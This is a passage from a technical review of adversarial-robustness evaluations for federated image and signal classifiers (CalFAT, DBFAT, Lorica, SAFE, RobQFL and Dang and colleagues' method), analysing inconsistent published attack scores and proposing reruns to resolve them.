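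The loss function accounts for much of the difference between the columns. Their PGD and CW attacks use the same number of steps and the same step size, but switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowers CalFAT's accuracy by 6.4 points and that of plain PGD training by 2.4. The gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

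where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. A cross-entropy attack therefore pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities, while the margin loss pushes only towards the strongest rival. If CalFAT's models spread their probability over several plausible classes, cross-entropy would waste part of each step. Nobody has tested this explanation on CalFAT. The drop is not extreme, though. The same switch cost 4.4 points on average across the 43 models that Croce and Hein tested.

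It is hard to tell whether the last 0.4 points are real. Scores varied by only about 0.1 points across the five training runs, but a score near 22% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of images alone.

A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues report two different AutoAttack scores for what appear to be the same CalFAT models:

| Concentration | PGD-20, both tables | AutoAttack, comparison with rivals | AutoAttack, comparison of loss functions | AutoAttack, plain PGD training |
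|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.5% | 25.66% | 20.35% | 21.28% |
| 0.2 | 29.4% | 26.32% | 22.96% | 24.92% |
| 0.3 | 31.0% | 26.84% | 23.21% | 23.64% |

CalFAT is more accurate under AutoAttack than plain PGD training at all three concentrations if its higher scores are right, but less accurate at all three if its lower scores are right. The higher score at 0.05 is suspect because CalFAT kept only 23.55% accuracy under CW, and AutoAttack, which runs much longer, should not be weaker. But plain PGD training also scores higher under AutoAttack than under CW at 0.05, so the comparison with rivals may overstate both methods' accuracy under AutoAttack.

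Other experiments suggest a small but real gain. Under AutoAttack, CalFAT led plain PGD training by 1.5 points when the clients used FedProx and by 1.7 when they used SCAFFOLD. With 100 clients, it led by 1.7 points under AutoAttack and 0.8 under PGD, but the AutoAttack scores were only 12.51% and 10.78%. A model that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" would score 10% under any attack, because no change to the image affects its answer.

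On SVHN, plain PGD training reached 19.55% accuracy on clean images and stayed between 19.3% and 19.7% under FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW. That is about the share of the most common digit in the test set, so the network had probably learned to predict one digit for nearly every image. AutoAttack still lowered its accuracy to 13.64%, so the predictions were not quite constant and the other four attacks had missed errors.

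### Weighting images by their distance from the boundary

In many of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the strongest competing method was a federated version of GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training), which gives more weight to training images that PGD can push across the decision boundary in a few steps. Because GAIRAT uses PGD to measure how close an image is to the boundary, it might train the network to slow PGD down without removing the errors, so testing it with other attacks is also important.

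The federated results are weak evidence of this. On CIFAR-10 with a concentration of 0.1, GAIRAT beat plain PGD training by 0.6 points under FGSM and 0.5 under PGD, but trailed it by 1.6 under CW and 0.5 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.2 points ahead under PGD and 1.5 behind under AutoAttack. But it was ahead under AutoAttack on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 at the other three concentrations, in the comparison with the doubtful scores. Mild gradient masking could explain the reversals, but so could ordinary variation between models. Chen and colleagues did not run the checks that would distinguish the two, such as a longer attack with several losses.

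DBFAT (decision boundary based federated adversarial training) also weights images by PGD's progress. For each image $i$ in a batch, the client counts the steps $d_i$ that PGD needs to cause an error, up to a maximum, and sets the weight to

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

In a batch of four images that need 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps, the weights are 0.94, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.44, so the client gives more weight to the fragile images. This effect almost disappears in larger batches. In a batch of 100 images that need five steps on average, an image that needs one step gets a weight of 0.998 and an image that needs ten gets 0.98.

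Removing the weights lowered DBFAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.16% to 48.44% and its average accuracy over four attacks from 27.80% to 25.89%. These drops are larger than such a small difference would probably cause, so the code may scale the weights differently from the published formula. The description is also inconsistent, because the weight multiplies the logits in one equation and the loss in a table of loss functions.

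DBFAT's other component uses the global model as a teacher. Write $f_k$ for the class probabilities from client $k$'s local model and $f_{\text{glob}}$ for those from the global model. The client minimises

$$\rho\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_k(\tilde{x}),\, y\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_k(\tilde{x})\,\|\,f_{\text{glob}}(x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term pulls the local model's output on the altered image towards the global model's output on the clean one. TRADES has a similar term, but uses the local model's own output on the clean image. The global model has learned indirectly from many clients' data, so it should be less biased towards the classes that one client holds.

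The strength $\beta$ needs tuning. On MNIST, raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowered the average accuracy over four attacks from 53.22% to 34.24%. Zhang and colleagues chose the best value for each dataset, which probably favours DBFAT if the other defences were not tuned as carefully.

### DBFAT's results attack by attack

Zhang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. They compared DBFAT with four other kinds of adversarial training at a limit of 0.031. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises differences between the logits for clean and altered images, and AVMixup trains on blends of the two with softened labels. The momentum iterative method (MIM) is an attack that repeats FGSM and carries over part of each step's direction into the next. These are the IID results, with the average of the four attacks other than AutoAttack added:

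| Training | Clean | FGSM | MIM | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.75% | 30.62% | 27.23% | 26.11% | 28.47% | 22.09% | 28.11% |
| ALP | 63.23% | 29.42% | 26.75% | 28.49% | 28.13% | 23.97% | 28.20% |
| TRADES | 68.58% | 31.53% | 25.92% | 25.49% | 23.07% | 20.89% | 26.50% |
| AVMixup | 70.28% | 29.51% | 26.22% | 26.34% | 24.07% | 22.25% | 26.54% |
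| DBFAT | 72.21% | 31.47% | 28.57% | 29.03% | 29.31% | 24.25% | 29.60% |

CW is 2.4 points weaker than PGD against the PGD-trained model but 2.4 points stronger against the TRADES model, so the comparison between the two models depends on the attack. TRADES is 0.9 points ahead under FGSM, but behind by 0.6 points under PGD, 1.2 under AutoAttack and 5.4 under CW. Testing only with FGSM would therefore favour TRADES, even though it is less robust under the other three attacks.

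DBFAT has the highest accuracy in every column except FGSM, where TRADES is slightly ahead. Its main gain over PGD training is again in clean accuracy, which is 13.5 points higher, compared with 2.2 points higher under AutoAttack. It leads ALP by only 0.3 points under AutoAttack.

DBFAT's lead over AVMixup can be larger under a stronger attack. On CIFAR-100 with non-IID data, it was 0.9 points under PGD and 3.0 points under AutoAttack. Square Attack was weaker than PGD against all five methods in that setting, so the most basic check for gradient masking showed no sign of it. On the 12-class ImageNet subset, DBFAT led AVMixup by 0.2 points under AutoAttack.

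Some of the other results cannot be right. On Fashion-MNIST with non-IID data, the undefended model has an accuracy of −1.40% under AutoAttack. On the same dataset, the TRADES model has 31.80% accuracy under CW and 39.61% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's 100-step attacks might occasionally miss an image that a shorter attack breaks, but they are unlikely to miss 8% of the test set. It is more likely that the two attacks were run on different test images or that one of the figures is wrong. If the CW figure is correct, the model's robust accuracy is at most 31.80%, regardless of the AutoAttack figure.

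On MNIST, the perturbation limit was 0.3, but the attack took only 20 steps of 0.01, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.20. This may be why FGSM beat MIM against the ALP and TRADES models in the non-IID test. Against DBFAT with IID data, the more thorough AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 59.39%, compared with 68.39% under PGD.

The non-IID comparison on CIFAR-10 overstates DBFAT's advantage over PGD training. Under AutoAttack, DBFAT scored 21.20% and PGD training scored 8.63%, but the PGD-trained model classified only 15.27% of clean images correctly, so its training had largely failed. Zhang and colleagues report 46.84% clean accuracy for PGD training in a separate set of non-IID experiments. AVMixup is a fairer comparison because its training did work, and DBFAT beat it by 1.8 points under AutoAttack.

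### Why an average over attacks hides the worst case

Zhang and colleagues often summarise robustness by averaging the accuracy under FGSM, MIM, PGD and CW. An attacker with the weights could run all four attacks on an image and keep whichever result fools the model, rather than choosing one attack at random.

Let $c_{a,i}$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ images and $A$ attacks,

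$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_a c_{a,i} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{a,i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{A}\sum_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{a,i}$$

Robust accuracy against several attacks can be measured as the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack, the lowest accuracy for any single attack in a published table, or the average accuracy across the attacks. All three are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and the average is the loosest.

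Take two invented models that classify the same ten clean images correctly:

| Attack | Images broken on model A | Accuracy of A | Images broken on model B | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9, 10 | 80% | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60% |
| PGD | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 60% | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% |
| CW | 4, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 50% | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% |
| Average | | 63% | | 53% |
| All three, image by image | 4 to 10 | 30% | 6 to 10 | 50% |

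An attacker who tries all three attacks breaks seven images on model A and only five on model B, even though model A's average accuracy across the attacks is ten points higher and the two models' lowest accuracies under any single attack are equal.

The published averages are misleading in a similar way. DBFAT leads ALP by 1.4 points on the four-attack average but by only 0.3 under AutoAttack. ALP and PGD training have nearly the same average, 28.20% and 28.11%, but ALP is 1.9 points ahead under AutoAttack. A paper can also report higher average robustness just by including a weak attack such as FGSM, which raises the average of every model it can't break.

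AutoAttack already combines the results of its four attacks image by image. FGSM, PGD and CW could be combined in the same way without running any more attacks, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report image-by-image results. Their tables give the lowest accuracy under any single attack, but not how much further the combination would lower it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

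Recent work has extended federated defences to large pre-trained networks and other kinds of data. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lorica*, adapted pre-trained vision transformers so that each client gets its own classifier on top of shared layers. Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, trained networks to interpret brain signals, with each client holding one person's recordings. *RobQFL* simulated federated quantum networks, and *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* studied attacks that one client makes on its own model and uses against another client's. Their tests cover different attacks:

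| Study | Attacks run | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, SparseFool, PAP | AutoAttack, DeepFool, either form of CW |
| Jia and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, Square Attack, RayS | DeepFool, original Carlini-Wagner, attacks adapted to the defence's normalisation |
| *RobQFL* | PGD | Every other attack |
| *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks* | BIM and three related attacks, all transferred | Any white-box attack on the defended model |

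**Personalised vision transformers.** SparseFool is related to DeepFool but changes only a few pixels. PAP uses the public pre-trained network to make one perturbation that works on many images. Qi and colleagues give no perturbation limit for any of the attacks, so their scores are hard to compare with those in other papers.

On CIFAR-10, Lorica's accuracy was 60.83% on clean images, 54.26% under FGSM and 57.52% under PGD. PGD was weaker than FGSM, which suggests poor settings or misleading gradients. Some of the rival methods' scores are stranger. On CIFAR-100, plain federated PGD training classified 12.45% of clean images correctly, but between 25% and 28% under each of the four attacks. A network trained on FGSM can sometimes infer the true label from the pattern FGSM adds, but PAP's perturbation does not depend on the label, so this leak cannot explain all four scores.

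Qi and colleagues report relative gains over the weakest rival of up to 35.3% in robustness and 55.0% in clean accuracy. In absolute terms, accuracy under PGD was 15.0 percentage points higher (57.52% versus 42.50%), and clean accuracy was 21.6 points higher. Compared with Sylva, an earlier version of the same method, accuracy was 2.5 points higher under PGD and 1.4 points higher under FGSM.

The study also includes an independent test of DBFAT. On CIFAR-10, DBFAT scored 2.4 points higher than plain federated PGD training under PGD attack and 0.3 points lower under FGSM. This advantage is smaller than in some of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons.

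These tests omit an obvious attacker, a participating client that has the shared layers and its own classifier but not the victim's. This client knows much more than the PAP attacker, who has only the public network, and slightly less than a white-box attacker.

SAFE, a defence for brain-computer interfaces, trains on FGSM examples while applying small worst-case changes to the model's weights. It also normalises each batch of brain recordings by that batch's own mean and spread, even at test time. Jia and colleagues always tested it on a person whose data no client had held. They limited the white-box perturbations to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 times the signal's standard deviation.

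FGSM training can leave a model open to longer attacks, so PGD and AutoAttack are sensible tests here. But Jia and colleagues report the results for individual attacks only as graphs, and their table averages over attacks. On a task with six imagined movements, where guessing gives about 17%, the accuracies were:

| Defence | Clean | White-box average | Black-box average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.53% | 10.28% | 26.20% |
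| Batch normalisation only | 42.27% | 12.94% | 40.85% |
| All three components | 41.86% | 27.75% | 41.32% |

The full defence improves white-box accuracy considerably, though accuracy under AutoAttack at the largest limit may be much lower than the average. The black-box column shows little about robustness, because batch normalisation alone nearly stops the black-box attacks while white-box attacks still cause errors on most recordings. Attackers without gradients have trouble finding these errors.

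Batch normalisation also complicates the test. Jia and colleagues used batches of eight, so the prediction for one recording depends on the other seven. AutoAttack normally drops an input once an attack on it succeeds, which can change the batch and therefore the predictions for the remaining inputs. A careful test would keep each recording in the same batch throughout, and would also try an attacker who can alter several recordings in that batch.

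The quantum networks in *RobQFL* used four simulated qubits to classify MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, which were shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels and limited to three classes. Adversarial training ran on 0%, 20%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the 15 clients. One summary score averages accuracy over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.5, and a second averages the first over the shares of clients trained adversarially.

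The second average, a combined score of 0.145, hides a large reversal. When clients trained with strong perturbations of 0.3 to 0.5, the first score was 0.179 with all clients taking part, the best result of any schedule at full participation. With 75% of clients it was 0.126, below the 0.136 scored without any adversarial training.

When clients were sorted by label, the combined score for training at a limit of 0.1 fell from 0.151 to 0.077 on MNIST and from 0.154 to 0.062 on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training generally made the models less robust in this setting. On Fashion-MNIST, models with some adversarial training kept 1% to 12% accuracy at moderate limits, compared with 21% for the model without any.

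The study used only PGD and gives neither the number of steps nor the step size. Repeated measurements of the same circuit vary randomly on real quantum hardware, so an attacker would also need to average the gradients.

The transfer study used BIM and three variants of iterated FGSM designed to carry over to other models, each with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255. Its defence combines adversarial training with a filter that splits each image into components by singular value decomposition and learns how much of each to keep. With IID data from CIFAR-10, a defended VGG-11 network scored 92.62% on clean images and between 79.87% and 85.39% under the transferred attacks. With non-IID data, scores under attack fell to between 49.89% and 53.59%.

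For comparison, RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021 kept 66.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit. The federated network is unlikely to be that much more robust. Transferred attacks are an easier test, and in the study they succeeded less often as the attacker's weights moved away from the victim's.

The server sends the client the global weights in every round, so the client could mount a stronger attack by computing gradients on those instead of on its own local model. A white-box test would also have to differentiate through the singular value decomposition. The derivative contains terms of the form $1/(\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_j^2)$, where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are singular values, and these terms become very large when the two values are nearly equal. PGD could fail for that reason alone, so the test would need a smooth approximation of the filter or a gradient-free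 attack alongside PGD.

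## Two studies that report all four attacks on federated models

Dang and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on the same federated CIFAR-10 models in 2023 and extended the work in December 2025. Many of the scores in their tables are inconsistent with one another, and some are impossible if every column describes the same model and the same images. The tables therefore may not provide a reliable direct ranking of the four attacks, which other federated studies also lack.

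### The training method

The method adapts earlier work on central training by Lin, Njilla and Xiong, who trained on PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples with softened labels and added random noise to the images at test time. In the federated version, each client does the following:

1. It makes PGD examples from its own images, with seven steps of 2/255 inside a limit of 8/255.
2. It adds noisy copies of its clean images. The noise is Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0–1 pixel scale.
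3. It flips and crops images at random.
4. It replaces each label with a soft label, which gives the true class a probability of 0.955 and every other class 0.005.
5. It trains a ResNet-18 on the result and sends the weights to the server, which averages them.

There were five or ten clients, and all of them took part in every round.

Dang and colleagues compared PGD and FGSM examples in central training and chose PGD. Under an FGSM attack, the PGD-trained model had 47.05% accuracy and the FGSM-trained one 27.27%. They used soft labels to reduce overfitting, gave the network's first layer smaller filters, and removed some of the steps that shrink the image. With noise in training and testing, the modified network had 65.41% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 44.82% for the standard one.

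Unusually, Dang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the test images before classifying them, using the same amount as in training. They reason that noise will disrupt a carefully calculated perturbation, while a model trained on noisy images will still classify them correctly. A standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, roughly three times the attacker's limit of eight. Neither paper describes an attack that takes the noise into account.

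The central model's accuracy under FGSM rose from 47.05% to 65.41% when noise was added to both the training and test images. The study attributes the gain to the training noise, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the test noise.

Dang and colleagues also report gains over Lin and colleagues' central method, from 47% to 65.41% under FGSM and from 36% to 83% under DeepFool. Lin and colleagues generated their attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, while Dang and colleagues wrote their own code for finer control. Different versions of DeepFool can give very different results on the same model, so the 47-point gain under DeepFool may come partly from the change of code.

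### The reported scores

The first seven rows of this table appear in both papers, and the 2025 paper adds the last four. "Shared" means every client also received 5,000 images from a common pool.

| Data | Clients | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | – | 78.65% | 65.41% | – | 83% | 81% |
| IID | 5 | 80.76% | 63.07% | 71% | 79% | 81% |
| IID | 10 | 66.23% | 51.51% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
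| One class per client | 10 | 10.97% | 1.61% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| One class, shared | 10 | 67.42% | 41.18% | 48% | 47% | 53% |
| Two classes per client | 10 | 57.82% | 54% | 59% | 62% | 57% |
| Two classes, shared | 10 | 85.04% | 63.97% | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| Dirichlet 0.4, shared, 1 local epoch | 5 | 72.07% | 56.24% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| Dirichlet 0.4, shared, 3 local epochs | 5 | 81.27% | 54.66% | 65% | 74% | 79% |
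| Dirichlet 0.4, shared, 1 local epoch | 10 | 73.59% | 51.42% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Dirichlet 0.4, shared, 3 local epochs | 10 | 78.56% | 55.53% | 68% | 79% | 78% |

In the row for ten IID clients, FGSM appears to be by far the strongest attack and PGD the weakest. PGD leaves higher accuracy than FGSM in all ten federated rows. The 2025 paper lists the same perturbation limit for both attacks, and the same PGD steps for testing as for training. Those steps are long enough to reach that limit, so PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM.

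In seven of the ten federated rows, accuracy is also higher under at least one attack than on clean images. Rounding could explain two of these rows, but not the one for the ten-client IID model, which correctly classified 66.23% of clean images and 77% of the images that PGD had altered.

The results also change oddly when the data goes from IID to two classes per client. Accuracy falls by 19 points under Carlini-Wagner, 18 under PGD and 14 under DeepFool, but rises from 51.51% to 54% under FGSM. (The 2023 paper gives the first two drops as 25% and 23.4%, which are relative figures.) Clean accuracy falls by more than eight points, so the two-class model is unlikely to be more robust. FGSM lowers accuracy by 14.7 points on the IID model and only 3.8 on the two-class model, which suggests that its single gradient step finds a smaller share of the perturbations that would fool the two-class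 model.

The one-class row without sharing gives the clearest evidence that something went wrong with PGD. FGSM reduced accuracy from 10.97% to 1.61%, so perturbations within the limit could make the model misclassify at least 85% of the images it had classified correctly. With the same limit, PGD left accuracy at 11%.

Results from other work also make 77% under PGD hard to believe. That figure is about ten points above the AutoAttack score of *RobustBench*'s leading model in 2021. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) proposed replacing adversarial training with soft labels and related methods, and reported about 50% under white-box iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

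### What could have produced these scores

Neither paper investigates the contradictions, so the explanations below are inferences from the published settings and numbers.

Dang and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner for only ten iterations, a tiny fraction of the usual search, with a learning rate of 0.01 and the constant $c$ between 0.00001 and 20. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, the attack was weaker than DeepFool even with 1,000 steps at the same learning rate. In five of the ten federated rows, accuracy under Carlini-Wagner is within 2.3 points of clean accuracy, as one would expect if the attack rarely changed a prediction.

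DeepFool stopped almost exactly on the boundary because its overshoot was 0.000001 instead of the usual 0.02. With that overshoot, DeepFool would need a fourth step to cross the boundary in the earlier curved example, and the margin would be about −0.000001 instead of −0.02. A tiny disturbance could then undo the misclassification.

The 2025 paper allows DeepFool up to 100 steps and gives no limit on distance. An attack with no distance limit should reduce accuracy to almost zero, so an accuracy of 76% means either that DeepFool often failed or that something later undid the errors it caused.

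**The test-time noise could undo many errors.** The earlier linear model, with weights $(3,-4)$, shows how much noise can do. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each pixel changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. The chance that it makes a negative score positive again depends on how far the attack went past the boundary:

| Attack | Score after the attack | Chance that noise restores the correct answer |
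|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, overshoot 0.000001 | −0.000001 | 50% |
| FGSM or PGD, limit 0.15 | −0.05 | 46% |
| FGSM or PGD, limit 0.20 | −0.40 | 21% |

Noise therefore helps most against attacks that stop at the boundary. This could make DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner (with its confidence parameter at zero, as here) look weaker than FGSM. It doesn't explain why PGD looks weaker than FGSM, since neither attack stops at the boundary and PGD usually raises the loss further.

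Noise at a flat boundary also cannot explain the size of the DeepFool scores. DeepFool leaves each image on the boundary between two classes, at most one of which is the true class. Noise is then equally likely to push the image to either side, so accuracy can be at most 50%. For the ten-client IID model, the images it originally classified correctly would contribute about 33 percentage points. The others would contribute at most 17, which would require the true class to always be the one across the boundary. The reported score is 76%, and eight of the ten federated rows are above 50%.

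Real boundaries curve, which can raise this ceiling. If the errors near an image form a narrow pocket inside the region of the correct class, noise will usually move the image out of the pocket and back into the correct class. But even if noise undid every successful attack, accuracy should only return to about the level for clean images, which for this model is ten points too low.

DeepFool can add a few points to a model's accuracy by pushing misclassified images into their true class. PGD cannot add them in the same way because it raises the loss on the true label.

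**The tests may have used few images.** All 30 federated scores for PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are whole numbers, while clean accuracy and nearly all the FGSM scores have two decimals. Dang and colleagues may have rounded them, or they may have run the three slower attacks on 100 images. In that case, the standard error of a score of 76% would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{100}} \approx 0.043$$

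or 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for 10,000 images. The order of the attacks on the two-class model, where the scores run from 54% to 62%, could then easily be chance.

The ten-client IID row would still be surprising. If the model classifies 66.23% of all test images correctly, a random sample of 100 would contain 76 or more correctly classified images only about once in 40 draws, even if the attacks had no effect. PGD's lead of 25 points over FGSM is about six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

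**Some scores may belong to different models or images.** The clean accuracy of 66.23% is unusually low, 14.5 points below the five-client result and also below what the ten-client models reached on skewed data with sharing. If the three whole-number scores in that row came from another training run with a clean accuracy near 80%, they would no longer exceed the clean accuracy, though 77% under PGD would still be implausibly high.

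Both papers also report 99.26% clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 test set. Such networks normally reach about 95% on test images and close to 100% on training images, so some of the tests may have used training images by mistake.

Gradients are unlikely to be rounding to zero here, because the soft labels discourage very large logits. The training loss is smallest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.955/0.005)$, or about 5.3, which is far too small for rounding to matter.

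### A speech study that separates randomness from training

Few other federated studies have used DeepFool. Yagnik (2023) ran it on federated CIFAR-10 models, along with FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, in the thesis *On the Robustness of Federated Learning towards Various Attacks*. The abstract reports that the attacks found adversarial examples but gives no accuracies to compare.

The emotion recognition study by Chang and colleagues is more useful, because it gives results with and without a random defence at test time. The model classifies spectrograms, images of how the frequencies in a recording change over time, into seven emotions. The defence enlarges each spectrogram by a small random amount and pads its edges. DeepFool ran for up to five steps with an overshoot of 0.02. These are the accuracies, averaged across the emotions:

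| Training | Attack | Attacked input | The same input, randomly resized and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FGSM | 20.82% | 47.91% |
| Ordinary | PGD | 9.96% | 41.55% |
| Ordinary | DeepFool | 2.96% | 71.34% |
| On FGSM examples | FGSM | 89.72% | 90.15% |
| On PGD examples | PGD | 87.31% | 89.20% |
| On DeepFool examples | DeepFool | 1.98% | 72.32% |

Without the random step, DeepFool reduces accuracy to almost zero. Chang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not help against it. This conclusion does not follow from the accuracy scores, because training may have made the necessary perturbations much larger, which would be visible only in the perturbation distances.

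With the random step, accuracy under DeepFool rises to more than 70%, well above the 50% maximum for noise at a flat boundary. So randomness that the attack doesn't account for can produce DeepFool scores close to those of Dang and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because resizing, unlike Gaussian noise, moves and stretches the perturbation, so it no longer lines up with the details it was meant to change.

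PGD also remained stronger than FGSM on the ordinarily trained speech model after resizing, which makes it less likely that randomness explains the reversed order on CIFAR-10.

Chang and colleagues attribute the recovery to DeepFool overfitting the model it attacks. A simpler description is that DeepFool attacked the model without its random step. An attacker who knew about the step could include it by averaging the gradient over every combination of size and position, since the published sizes allow only 175. Athalye and colleagues defeated the same kind of defence on photographs, where there were far more combinations.

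### What data sharing contributes

Dang and colleagues borrowed Zhao and colleagues' idea of sharing data. They set aside 1,000 training images from each CIFAR-10 class as a common pool, and in the main experiments they gave every client 500 images per class.

With ten clients, the 40,000 images outside the pool come to about 4,000 per client. Each client then receives 5,000 more from the pool, which the papers call a small portion even though it is larger than the client's own share. In the one-class split, a client ends up with 4,500 images of its own class and 500 of each other class, the same nine-to-one ratio as cats to dogs in the earlier example.

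The scores improve in every column when clients share data, for both the one-class and the two-class split. The one-class model goes from 10.97% to 67.42% on clean images and from 1.61% to 41.18% under FGSM. Sharing almost certainly helps, because the problems with the individual attacks are unlikely to produce gains this large and consistent. How much it helps is less clear, because the two-class model with sharing reached 85.04% clean accuracy, six points more than the central model, and skewed data should not make a model better than one trained on everything at once.

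The 2025 paper varied the amount of sharing, using five clients with two classes each, 50 rounds and only FGSM:

| Share of the pool given to each client | Images received | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 26.67% | 24.54% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 62.40% | 50.92% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 70.09% | 54.79% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 75.29% | 51.51% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 73.31% | 56.64% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 73.77% | 56.16% |

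The first 1,000 images add 26 points under FGSM, and the next 9,000 add at most six. Dang and colleagues appear to have trained only one model per setting, so the drop at 80% and the peak at 90% may be variation between runs.

They fitted a curve to the results so that others could predict accuracy under FGSM from the share of the pool:

$$y = 0.0996\,\ln(x) + 0.3529$$

The paper defines $x$ as the sharing percentage, but the formula is then undefined at 0% and predicts 81% accuracy at full sharing, where the measured value was 56.16%. The coefficients fit the data if $x$ is instead the position of each setting in the list, from 1 for no sharing to 11 for full sharing.

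The 2025 study's introduction overstates the damage from skewed data. It describes a fall in clean accuracy from 66.23% to 26.67% when clients have two classes each, but the first figure comes from ten clients and 100 rounds, and the second from five clients and 50 rounds. When both settings use ten clients and 100 rounds, accuracy falls from 66.23% to 57.82%.

Sharing data also gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect, because clients contribute part of their own data to the pool. Sharing is easier to justify when a public dataset with the same classes already exists.

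### The claimed gain over CalFAT

Dang and colleagues compare their method with CalFAT on five clients with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, and report higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Their clean accuracy is 68.52%, compared with 64.69% for CalFAT. Under FGSM, CalFAT scores 35.02%, while they report their own method's accuracy as 50.17% in the text but 54.66% in the table.

The lower figure is probably right, which makes the claimed lead about 15 percentage points. The text describes a 43.3% improvement, which is the relative gain from 35.02% to 50.17%. The higher figure is also the FGSM score of another model, trained on less skewed data with three local epochs, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong table.

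The paper says that both methods used the same experimental setting. But the CalFAT scores match those that Chen and colleagues published to within 0.01 points, which suggests that Dang and colleagues copied them instead of training CalFAT again. If so, the two models differ in much more than the training method:

| | CalFAT, as published | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small convolutional network | Modified ResNet-18 |
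| Shared images | None | 5,000 per client |
| Noise at test time | None described | Standard deviation of 0.1 |
| Labels | Ordinary | Soft |

The network alone may explain the lead. Chen and colleagues also trained CalFAT with a ResNet-18, which raised clean accuracy from 64.85% to 76.73% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 31.19% to 47.85%. This CalFAT model is eight points more accurate on clean images than Dang and colleagues' model. Chen and colleagues don't report the ResNet-18's accuracy under FGSM, but their small network was 3.9 points more accurate under FGSM than under PGD. A similar gap would put the ResNet-18 at about 52% under FGSM, slightly above Dang and colleagues' 50.17%, without using shared images or noise.

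The noise probably favours Dang and colleagues' model further. Their central model's FGSM score was 18 points higher when they used noise in training and testing, and an attacker who accounted for the noise might remove much of that gain. Sharing data may still correct label skew better than CalFAT does, but this comparison does not test that. The two methods could also work together, since CalFAT's correction can use whatever class mix a client has after sharing.

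### Reruns that would settle the questions

Most of the uncertainty would disappear if somebody tested the existing models again, without any new training:

1. **Use one set of images.** Run every attack on the same 10,000 test images and the same saved model. Count an image as an error if the model misclassifies it before the attack, so that no attack can appear to raise accuracy.
2. **Remove the noise.** If PGD then leaves lower accuracy than FGSM, the noise caused the reversal. If PGD still leaves more, the likely causes are a fault in its code or misleading gradients, and a longer run with the margin loss and several restarts would help to tell them apart.
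3. **Attack the model with its noise.** Average the gradient over many draws of noise at each PGD step, then test the result on fresh draws. With 100 draws, 20 steps and 1,000 images, this takes two million gradients, far fewer than a full Carlini-Wagner evaluation.
4. **Report distances for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.** Use an overshoot of 0.02 for DeepFool and at least 1,000 steps per constant for Carlini-Wagner, again without noise. The L2 distances would then give a robustness curve for each model.

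The comparison with CalFAT needs new training. Four runs on the modified ResNet-18 would be enough, one for each combination of using or omitting CalFAT's correction and the shared images. Testing all four models with the same attacks, first without noise and then with it, would separate the effect of each choice.
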